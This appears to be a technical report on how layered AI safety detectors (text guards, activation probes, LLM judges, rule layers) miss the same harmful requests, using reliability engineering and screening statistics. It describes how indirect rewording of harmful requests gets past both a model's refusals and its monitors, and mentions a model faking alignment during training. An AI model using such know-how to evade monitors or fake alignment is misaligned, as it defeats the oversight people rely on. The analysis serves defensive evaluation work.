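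When failures are this rare, even a tiny phi can greatly increase how often programs fail together. The published counts imply that two of the programs chosen at random would both fail on about 13 inputs in a million, 36 times as often as if their failures were independent. For two programs with the average failure rate of 0.07%, that corresponds to a phi of only 0.018. The same would apply to very good detectors, so multiplying their small miss rates can badly underestimate how often they miss together, even when the correlation looks negligible.

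### The dispute over the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the students had worked too casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered the experiment. In their later study with six programs, the 82 faults that programmers removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

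Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence. Programs with different faults can still make a voter fail if they fail on the same input, and in their experiment faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code had often caused such joint failures. They found no evidence that the later Los Angeles study had tested for this. A larger NASA study, with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, did test for it and also rejected independence, even though it used a development method close to the one the critics preferred and one of them took part.

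The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, and the original paper claimed little more. In it, Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still be worthwhile. Their data support the second point. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs with a majority vote, a nearly twentyfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the expected improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

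Independence is hard to test directly when the predicted joint failure rate is very low. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. AI detectors miss far more often than such software fails, so their joint misses are easier to count, but confirming a very low joint miss rate still takes a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that a stack misses fewer than 1 harmful exchange in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 known harmful exchanges with no misses. In the running example, that is every harmful exchange for 300 days. The software results don't show how often today's AI detectors miss the same cases, which requires separate measurements.

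### Forcing the detectors to differ

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the teams draw from one population of possible programs, so the same inputs are difficult for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if developers deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function. For one detector built by method A and another by method B,

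joint miss rate = E[θ_A × θ_B] = m_A × m_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where m_A and m_B are the average miss rates of the two methods. The covariance takes the place of the variance in the earlier formula, and unlike a variance it can be negative. It is negative if exchanges that are difficult for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than independence predicts.

Suppose half of all harmful exchanges are blunt requests and half are disguised ones. Method A misses 2% of the blunt requests and 18% of the disguised ones, and method B does the reverse. Each method misses 10% overall.

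| Pair | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Two detectors built by the same method | 1.64% |
| Prediction from independence | 1% |
| One detector built by each method | 0.36% |

Even if the covariance is positive, mixing methods usually helps. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, E[θ_A × θ_B] is never more than the geometric mean of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²], the joint miss rates of the two same-method pairs. If those two rates are equal, a mixed pair is at least as good on average as a same-method pair, and strictly better unless each case is exactly as hard for one method as for the other. If one method is much better, two detectors built with it may still beat the mixed pair.

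This supports pairing a probe with a separate classifier, but it doesn't show that such a pair has the negative covariance needed to do better than detectors with independent errors. Two methods can look very different and still tend to err on the same exchanges, perhaps because both were trained on the same labelled examples. Forced diversity also doesn't help with exchanges that neither method can detect.

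### The beta factor

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other safety systems often use a simpler correction called the beta factor. It is the share β of a component's failures that come from a common cause which disables all the similar components at once. If each of n components fails with probability m, and both m and β are fairly small, the probability that all of them fail is approximately

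β × m + ((1 − β) × m)ⁿ

With a 10% miss rate and a β of 10%, two detectors together miss about 1.8% of harmful exchanges, and three miss about 1.1%. Adding more detectors never brings the rate below 1%. When misses are rare, a second detector can therefore reduce them by a factor of at most about 1/β. The mixture in which 5% of harmful exchanges are invisible to every detector has nearly the same form, with a β of 51%, because each detector misses 9.75% of exchanges and all of them miss the same 5%.

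Detectors can fail together because of a cause outside them. Two classifiers that receive the same truncated transcript will both miss anything that appears only in the omitted part. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, make a similar point about aircraft, where software that processes sensor data can be a single point of failure for otherwise diverse control programs. They cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor algorithm for filtering such data.

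The beta factor is useful because analysts must state how much the components share in order to use it, but its value often comes from experience with other systems. It also counts every shared failure as a failure of all components, whereas in practice a cause may affect three detectors out of five. A developer with no joint measurements could still calculate the result for several values of β rather than implicitly assuming it is zero.

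### When multiplication is still valid

Littlewood and Rushby think that many people drew too negative a conclusion from the experiments. If two safety channels each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, it doesn't follow that the pair fails on 1 in a million, but the pair may still be much more reliable than either channel alone. They point to the diverse flight-control software in Airbus aircraft, which has been used very heavily with apparently no critical failure. They acknowledge that such evidence gives little idea of how large the benefit is, even on average, and that the reliability of a particular system remains very hard to estimate.

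They found one situation where multiplying probabilities is justified. It came from work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor, as under the OR rule. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. An assessor can therefore estimate the probability that it is imperfect, instead of how often it fails.

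Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault. If the simple system is perfect, the pair never fails. If it is imperfect, the cautious assumption is that it fails whenever the complex system does. The probability that the pair fails is then at most p_A × p_B. The two probabilities can be multiplied because, once they are known, whether the simple system is imperfect is independent of whether the complex one fails on a random demand.

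A trained classifier could hardly be perfect, because every classifier described so far misses some harmful cases, but a short rule that blocks an AI agent from using a particular tool might be. If a monitor misses 10% of an agent's attempts at a forbidden action and there is a 5% chance that the rule has a flaw, the chance that a random attempt gets past both is at most 0.5%. This figure is an average over two possibilities. If the rule is sound, no attempts get through, and if it is flawed, up to 10% might. The rule also covers only actions that the developer can define exactly, which excludes most of the harmful requests that classifiers have to judge.

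In practice, assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and Littlewood and Rushby show that this uncertainty can reintroduce dependence. An assessor who has misunderstood what the system must prevent may be too optimistic about both numbers. The product of the two best estimates would then be too low, even though the formula is correct.

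## How far deployed kinds of AI detectors miss the same cases

The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent, but students wrote them in the 1980s for an imaginary missile system. Two studies from autumn 2026 counted how often current kinds of AI detector miss the same cases. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested detectors that screen requests to a chatbot, and *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested detectors that check an agent's actions before they run. Neither study included an adversary who adapted to the detectors.

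### Detectors that catch what the model refuses anyway

Karne took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and used a language model to reword each one indirectly, directly and bluntly. Two people checked a sample and judged that the versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of cases. Karne then sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, and counted it as answered if Gemma complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

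Seven detectors classified the same requests. Four were text guards, language models that classify requests as safe or unsafe. Two were probes on Gemma's activations. The last, Latent Guard, measures whether those activations are closer to the average for known harmful prompts or for known harmless ones. Karne set each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. The table gives the results for the indirect wordings.

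| Detector | Sensitivity on requests Gemma refused | Sensitivity on requests Gemma answered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |

All seven detectors caught a smaller share of the requests that Gemma answered than of those it did not answer. This was also true of the direct and blunt wordings. The main results held for a second model, Qwen3-32B.

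The sensitivity that matters here is a conditional one. Refusals and detectors work in parallel, so a harmful request succeeds only if the model answers it and the detector passes it:

joint miss rate = share of harmful requests the model answers × detector's miss rate on those requests

Benchmarks normally measure a detector's sensitivity on all harmful requests, including the many that the model would have refused. On the direct wordings, the attention probe caught 94% of all harmful requests and had an AUROC of 0.99. Gemma answered 11% of these requests. If the probe had missed 6% of those, as it did overall, about 0.7% of all the requests would have got past both Gemma's refusals and the probe. But the probe caught only 68% of the requests Gemma answered, so 3.5% got past both, five times as many.

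For the indirect wordings, the phi between refusals and detections implied by the table ranges from 0.08 for gpt-oss-safeguard to 0.49 for the attention probe. The two probes and Latent Guard have the three highest values, probably because they use the activations of the same model that decides whether to refuse. Anthropic's tests showed that a probe can complement a separate classifier, but a probe may still add little to the model's own refusals.

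Karne traced the overlap to explicitness, meaning how openly a request states its aim. Gemma's activations contain a direction that tracks how harmful a request seems, and the reading along it fell as the wording became softer, even when the intent stayed the same. A similar reading inside Qwen3Guard also fell. To test whether explicitness affects the guard's verdict, Karne measured the average difference in its activations between blunt and indirect versions of requests, then added that difference while the guard processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%, with the text unchanged. A random change of the same size had no effect, while a difference computed from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%. Both the model and the guard therefore seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne tried this on only one guard and regards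 the result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof of it.

Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more indirectly. Karne graded the answers against the original requests to check whether the indirect versions were just milder requests that Gemma was right to answer. For 297 of the 344 requests, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Human annotators rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful.

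A better objection is that the mix of requests may not match real use. Only 14 of the 647 original requests were indirect, and Gemma answered 60 of the 647 in their original wording. If real users write like these benchmarks, far fewer requests would get through. But benchmark requests may well be blunter than real ones, and these data don't show how indirect actual misuse is.

### Why a second detector barely helped

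Karne also combined the seven detectors in all 21 pairs under the OR rule and counted how many of the 344 requests got past each pair. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 108, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone flagged 1%. When gpt-oss-safeguard alone was set to flag 1.8% as well, it let through 116. With thresholds tightened so that each combination flagged 1% in total, the best pair let through 163, every other pair let through more, and all seven detectors together let through 184.

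Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests than they would have with independent errors, but by at most about 13%. With independent errors, the best pair would have missed 149 requests, only four fewer than the best single detector. Most of the lost benefit came from splitting the allowed false-positive rate between two detectors. WildGuard alone missed 177 of the 344 requests at a false-positive rate of 1%, but 221 at 0.5%, which is about each detector's share in a pair.

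The small excess doesn't show that these detectors are nearly independent on harmful requests in general, because the 344 requests are all ones where softer wording had already got past Gemma. This removes much of the variation in wording that makes some requests easier to catch than others. Suppose a service received the indirect, direct and blunt versions in equal numbers. Llama Guard 3 misses 85%, 23% and 6% of them respectively, and Qwen3Guard misses 60%, 11% and 1%. Even if the two guards erred independently within each wording, they would both miss 17.9% of all requests, about twice the 9.1% found by multiplying their overall miss rates. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect of varying difficulty.

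Averaging WildGuard's and gpt-oss-safeguard's rankings of the requests, instead of using the OR rule, reduced the number of requests that got past the pair to 133. For the other 20 pairs, averaging did not beat the best single detector.

A false-positive rate of 1% is far too high for the running example. At 0.1%, the strictest rate Karne tried, the best detector let through 298 of the 344 requests, and Qwen3Guard let through all of them.

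### Retraining a guard to ignore wording

If the guard learned to rely on blunt wording, different training data might correct that. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, resetting the threshold each time to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The sensitivity column below covers indirect requests that Gemma answered.

| Training data | Sensitivity | False positives on indirect harmless requests | False positives on harmless requests with alarming words |
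|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, with extra harmless examples and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Training on all three wordings of the harmful requests nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. All the indirectly worded examples in its training data were labelled unsafe, so it learned to treat indirectness as a warning sign. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data removed most of these false flags and kept sensitivity at 89%.

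The remaining drawback was more false flags on harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a programmer's question about killing a process. The guard flagged 9.4% of these, compared with 0.4% before retraining. For the last row of the table, Karne added harmless examples with such words and penalised the guard for changing its verdicts on harmless text. This roughly halved the false flags, but sensitivity to harmful requests that use persuasion fell from 36% to 23%.

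Adding hard negatives to the training data, an apparent remedy for false flags, made the guard miss more harmful requests. When Karne added 1,350 of them to harmful and harmless requests in three wordings, average sensitivity on 24 unseen test sets fell from 55% to 44%, its level before any retraining. When added to the harmful requests in their original wording, the same examples reduced sensitivity on the answered requests to 4%. The hard negatives were also worded indirectly, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

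### Rules and judges for agent actions

Yang's detectors were less alike than Karne's. One was a layer of 174 rules that search text for fixed patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models). Yang tested them on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as commands, of which 560 were labelled as ones to block.

Two of the Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules missed slightly more than either judge, at 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges both missed only 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

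Yang expresses these results as multiplication-equivalent layers, the number of independent detectors that would produce the observed joint miss rate if each had the stack's average miss rate. The average is the geometric mean, g, which for two detectors is the square root of the product of their miss rates. With P as the joint miss rate, the number of layers n solves gⁿ = P, so

n = ln P / ln g

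For the two judges, g is 10.5% and P is 5.2%, which gives 1.3 layers. For the rules and the judge, g is 11.9% and P is 1.25% before rounding, which gives 2.1 layers. A pair can score above 2 if its members miss the same cases slightly less often than they would if their misses were independent.

Complete overlap does not always give a score of 1. The joint miss rate can't exceed the miss rate of the better detector, so the lowest possible score is

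floor = ln(smallest individual miss rate) / ln g

The floor is 1 when the miss rates are equal and rises as they move apart. For the rules and the judge, the floor is 1.06, far below their score of 2.1. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the actions. Pairing it with the judges gave floors of 1.83 to 1.88. The range of possible scores was therefore very narrow, and the actual scores of 1.91 to 1.97 could be misread as a sign of near independence. The ceiling on phi described earlier causes the same kind of misreading.

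The scores also depend on what counts as a miss, because a detector could request human review instead of blocking an action. GPT-5.5 requested review for 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those requests count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses, and the choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. In a system without reviewers, they should count as misses.

| Stack, with requests for review counted as misses | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
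|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| All four judges | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.77 |

The last figure is very uncertain because only two actions got past all five detectors. Still, four judges were worth fewer layers than one judge with the rules.

A detector's own accuracy was a poor guide to how many of the other detectors' misses it caught. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, on the stricter count, but caught none of the cases that any group of three judges had missed. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang also counted how many of the group's misses another detector would catch. Across the four groups, the original rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22.

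### What the comparison left unidentified

The rules' developers had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions in Yang's test set and had added rules when cases in a second exposed gaps. The rules missed about 6% of the actions they should have blocked in these two collections, but 53% in the third, which covered areas they were not written for. Adding a detector that misses half the cases only halves the joint miss rate, even if its errors are independent of the other detectors' errors.

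On code snippets from another research team, every detector missed most cases. Yang scored each pair of detectors on a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (independence). The rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and two judges paired together scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other, but the rules and judges were no longer close to independent.

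Even on the original actions, Yang could not establish that the rules and the judges erred independently. Before collecting most of the judges' final verdicts, Yang decided to count the rules and a judge as nearly independent only if their odds ratio was between 0.5 and 2, where 1 means no association. None of the four pairs passed, and for three of them the sample was too small to pass even if the errors were perfectly independent. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.31 to 10.

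The study also compared detectors at their usual settings and, unlike Karne, didn't hold the total false-positive rate fixed. Its results therefore can't show whether adding the rules works better than making one judge stricter.

Yang estimated how much of the overlap between judges' misses came from hard cases. For each pair of judges, Yang scored each action's difficulty as the share of other detectors that missed it, then compared actions of similar difficulty. Difficulty explained 54% to 62% of the excess joint misses when the score used only the other judges, but 32% to 48% when it also included the rules. The rules' misses carry little information about which actions are hard for judges, so including them makes the score less accurate.

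An imperfect score leaves some of the difficulty unmeasured, so the unexplained part is not evidence of a shared flaw. Yang also checked whether disguised commands made judges fail together. Judges tended to fail together less often on these commands, but no pair jointly missed more than three of them. The cause of joint misses matters because retraining might help with a flaw shared by the judges, whereas replacing one judge with another would do little about cases that are hard for any model.

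### Shared errors on other tasks

Yang cites two 2025 studies that found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from different vendors agree on most of the cases that both get wrong (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*). Goel, Struber and colleagues found that models that share more errors are worse at overseeing one another (*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*). Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) report that the second study also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*).

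Hossain and colleagues tested judges that choose the better of two answers. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of the pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Some of this correlation could come from wrong labels in the test set, because good judges will seem to err together whenever a label is wrong. If 4% of labels were wrong, judges with independent errors and a measured error rate of 8% would show a correlation of about 0.43. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of labels in a test with weaker judges, the correlation hardly changed. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so wrong labels accounted for a much smaller share of their apparent errors.

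Researchers often convert such correlations into an effective number of judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

As the number of judges n grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is their average correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges is worth more than two independent ones. This measure describes how much information the average of the judges' verdicts contains, but doesn't give the rate at which they all miss the same case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

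Programs written by language models show the same pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues that resembles the Knight-Leveson experiment, with twelve language models in place of the students. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote of five programs still improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

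### Failure conditions shared by alignment methods

The refusals in a stack come from training, and training methods may also share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions in which the methods might fail. They used arguments and published research, not new experiments, and call the analysis exploratory.

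Three of the methods fit easily into current training. Developers can train a model on human ratings, on ratings from another AI, or on the judgements of a supervisor weaker than the model itself. In Dung and Mai's assessment, all three could fail under the same five conditions:

- the model's abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps;
- the model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals;
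- narrow training on something harmful, such as insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas;
- checking an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The last condition could make six of the seven methods fail. Methods that avoid most of the other conditions tend to be expensive or hard to combine with current models. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate, where AIs argue before a human judge, with direct changes to a model's internal representations. According to their table, these two methods would share only the last condition.

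These judgements about what could go wrong don't include probabilities, so they can't be used to estimate phi for any pair of methods. Some entries are also debatable. Dung and Mai write that a method based on breaking tasks into smaller parts may be prone to deception and collusion between AIs, but they mark it as safe from both in their table. The analysis is most useful for identifying conditions to test. For example, a developer who adds another round of similar training to improve refusals should check whether the new training fails in the same situations as the old.

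### What seems to reduce the overlap

The best-supported way to reduce shared misses is to use a different mechanism, as Yang's rules do. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses a model of common-cause failures and similarly recommends a deterministic check, one that follows fixed rules, for the most important decisions. Using models from several vendors lowers the correlation between their failures but doesn't bring it near zero. However, Yang tested only one rule layer good enough to reveal much about independence, and rules can't recognise every harmful request.

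In Karne's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from a written policy, was nearly independent of five of the six other detectors on the 344 requests. This may be partly because 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs. Random variation lowers the correlation between detectors without making either one better.

Adding weak detectors can also lower accuracy, even when their errors have little correlation with those of the stronger detectors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight models. Yet a majority vote of eleven judges of both kinds was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok judges on their own.

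Using models trained by different companies has helped less consistently. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product descriptions, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between pairs of leading models from the same provider (0.40) and from different providers (0.42). When Yang paired a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with the other judges, each pair was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, no better than pairs of Claude judges. Karne's retraining achieved much more because it targeted a cue that the model and the guard were known to share.

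The evidence is mixed on whether detectors with different inputs miss different cases. Karne's probes use activations instead of text, but they overlapped with refusals more than most text guards did. A user's record might help more, because rewording a request doesn't change it. OpenAI describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations, but neither Karne nor Yang tested a detector with this kind of input.

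Human reviewers work differently from software and are trained differently. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that such differences reduce risk more than the accuracy of either a person or an AI does, because a consistent AI can catch human lapses caused by fatigue or inattention. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that people and AI may fail on the same ambiguous cases. It cites breast screening, where lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. A reviewer is therefore more likely to catch an AI's arbitrary mistakes than its misses on hard cases.

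Testing each layer alone can't show how often the layers miss the same cases, whatever mix a developer chooses. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra without the classifiers that protect the model in production. The results measure how often refusals fail, but not how many of those failures the classifiers would catch. Karne's method could measure this by running the classifiers on only the requests that the model answered, which would require a few thousand sampled responses and a model to judge them.

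## Estimating error rates when most misses are never seen

Karne and Yang counted the misses that detectors share by using requests and actions already labelled as harmful. A developer watching live traffic has no such labels, but can still easily estimate a detector's false-positive rate. Almost all traffic is harmless, so the share of a random sample that the detector flags is very close to that rate. With 10,000 exchanges, the developer can measure a rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. In the running example, staff can recheck the 86 exchanges that the three-stage stack flags each day and count the 5 that are harmless.

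Sensitivity is much harder to estimate. It is the 81 harmful exchanges the stack catches each day divided by the total number of harmful exchanges, which includes the 19 it misses. Those 19 are among the nearly 10 million exchanges it passed, most of which nobody has read.

### Verification bias

If reviewers check only what the stack flags, every harmful exchange they confirm is one the stack caught, so its measured sensitivity is 100%. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. It is common in screening because doctors mostly reserve the definitive test for people with positive results. Men with a low PSA reading rarely have a biopsy, for example, so few of the cancers the test misses enter the data.

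In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer.

| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

The scan caught 50 of the 55 cancers found by biopsy, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the 100 people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the 400 with normal ones. The correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 applies the cancer rate among the biopsied people in each group to the whole group. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among the 100. One in eight biopsies after a normal scan did, which implies 50 among the 400. The corrected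 sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were as likely to have cancer as those who did not. This assumption fails when a doctor orders biopsies for patients with normal scans because they have symptoms, or when a developer audits only the passes that users have complained about.

Even when the assumption holds, the result depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers point out that this problem is normal for screening programmes, which are designed to have few false negatives. They cite a study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have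 lowered to 70%.

In the running example, the true sensitivity is 81%, but staff cannot get an estimate near that by auditing 100,000 randomly chosen passes from one day. They will find no harmful exchange 83% of the time, and the corrected sensitivity will then be 100%. If they find one, it represents 100 in the day's traffic, and the estimate falls to 81 out of 181, or 45%.

A developer might instead have experts check the items the detectors flag and a language model check the items they pass. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification, and warns that using the better reference test only for positive results makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A language model with the same blind spots as the detectors would wrongly label the harmful items they missed as harmless.

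### Easy test cases

Developers can avoid searching live traffic by measuring sensitivity on a collection of known harmful cases. The result then depends on how difficult those cases are to detect, which epidemiologists call the spectrum effect. This effect can be large, as it was for the sheep infection that Mathevon and colleagues studied. Tests for the infection become more sensitive as the disease progresses, and researchers had traditionally evaluated them on animals with infections confirmed by culture or tissue examination, which leaves out many latent cases. When Mathevon and colleagues studied young ewes without obvious symptoms, they estimated that the two blood tests caught only 17% and 18% of infections.

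Language models that judge other AI systems can show a similar drop. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues caution that length may not be the only cause. Karne's results on indirect wording suggest a similar drop for harmful requests.

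Collecting test cases from past flags combines the spectrum effect with verification bias. Suppose half of all harmful exchanges are blatant and half are subtle, and a detector catches 98% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 59% overall. About 83% of the exchanges it catches are blatant. If the developer builds a second detector with the same two rates and tests it on those catches, its measured sensitivity will be about 85% instead of 59%, even if the two detectors err independently within each kind. The estimate is too high because the test set contains few subtle exchanges, which make up nearly all the misses.

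### Working back from the flag rate

If a developer knows a detector's error rates, the flag rate reveals how much harm there is in the traffic, including the harm the detector missed. In Bayes' rule, the flag rate p is b × s + (1 − b) × f, where b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Solving for b gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

b = (p − f) / (s − f)

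A detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.00094% of the running example's traffic. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 94% gives the correct base rate of 0.001%. But the calculation depends on the tiny difference between the flag rate and the false-positive rate. If the developer had measured the false-positive rate as 0.99%, the formula would give about 1,160 harmful exchanges a day instead of 100. At 1.01%, it would give about minus 960.

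When false positives greatly outnumber harmful cases, the formula is still algebraically correct but useless in practice. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a variance formula. By that formula, the developer would need about 11 billion exchanges known to be harmless, or three years of the service's entire traffic, to bring the standard error from the false-positive rate alone down to 10 harmful exchanges a day.

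The whole stack gives a better estimate because its false-positive rate, about 1 in 2 million, is well below the base rate. Of its 86 daily flags, 81 are correct, and dividing 81 by a sensitivity of 81% gives the correct total of 100 harmful exchanges. But this estimate depends on the sensitivity, which is unknown. A developer who believed it was 95% would calculate a total of 85 and conclude that the stack missed 4 a day instead of 19.

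Researchers have recently applied the formula to language models that grade other models' answers. The base rate in this setting is the share of correct answers, which is rarely tiny, so the subtraction causes less trouble. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time would get a raw score of 60%, which the formula corrects to 50%. In their simulations, 95% confidence intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the judge's error rates contained the true value about 95% of the time.

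The correction fails when the judge's error rates differ from those in the labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but applying one shared set of error rates to both models put Gemma 3 behind by 22 points with one judge and 33 with another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that the correction was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 runs. Adding human checks on a random sample reduced the largest bias below 0.3 points.

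### Estimating accuracy without a reference standard

Flag counts from a single detector reveal little about its accuracy. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, calculates that when a classifier has labelled 1,000 items, knowing how often it gave each label still leaves about a quarter of a million possible combinations of correct and incorrect answers. Comparing two detectors provides more information, because the pattern of agreement depends on how often each is right.

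Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed when the results of two tests are enough to estimate the error rates of both. They give both tests to everyone in two populations with different disease rates. Each person has one of four possible results: both tests positive, only the first, only the second, or neither. The shares of people with each result add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent equations, and two supply six. The six unknowns are two sensitivities, two specificities and two base rates. With one population, there would be only three equations for five unknowns.

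This method is a form of latent-class analysis, in which analysts infer a hidden variable, here the true condition, from several imperfect indicators. It requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations and the tests to err independently of one another among the sick and among the healthy.

Hui and Walter applied their method to two tuberculosis tests, using data on 555 people from an American school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The agreement is encouraging, but those patients came from the same sanatorium study. The method's assumption that the tests err independently is also doubtful. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable for tests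 with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both tuberculosis tests were skin tests on the arm.

If the tests may share errors, the model has two more unknowns, the covariance between the tests among sick people and the covariance among healthy people. That makes eight unknowns for six equations, so the model is unidentifiable, meaning that different sets of error rates predict exactly the same data, however large the sample.

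In a hypothetical example, two detectors examine 10,000 exchanges from suspect accounts and, for simplicity, neither ever flags a harmless one.

| | If misses are independent | If misses are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 500 | 800 |
| Sensitivity of each detector | 80% | 50% |
| Flagged by both | 320 | 320 |
| Flagged by the first only | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged by the second only | 80 | 80 |
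| Flagged by neither | 9,520 | 9,520 |
| Harmful exchanges that both miss | 20 | 320 |

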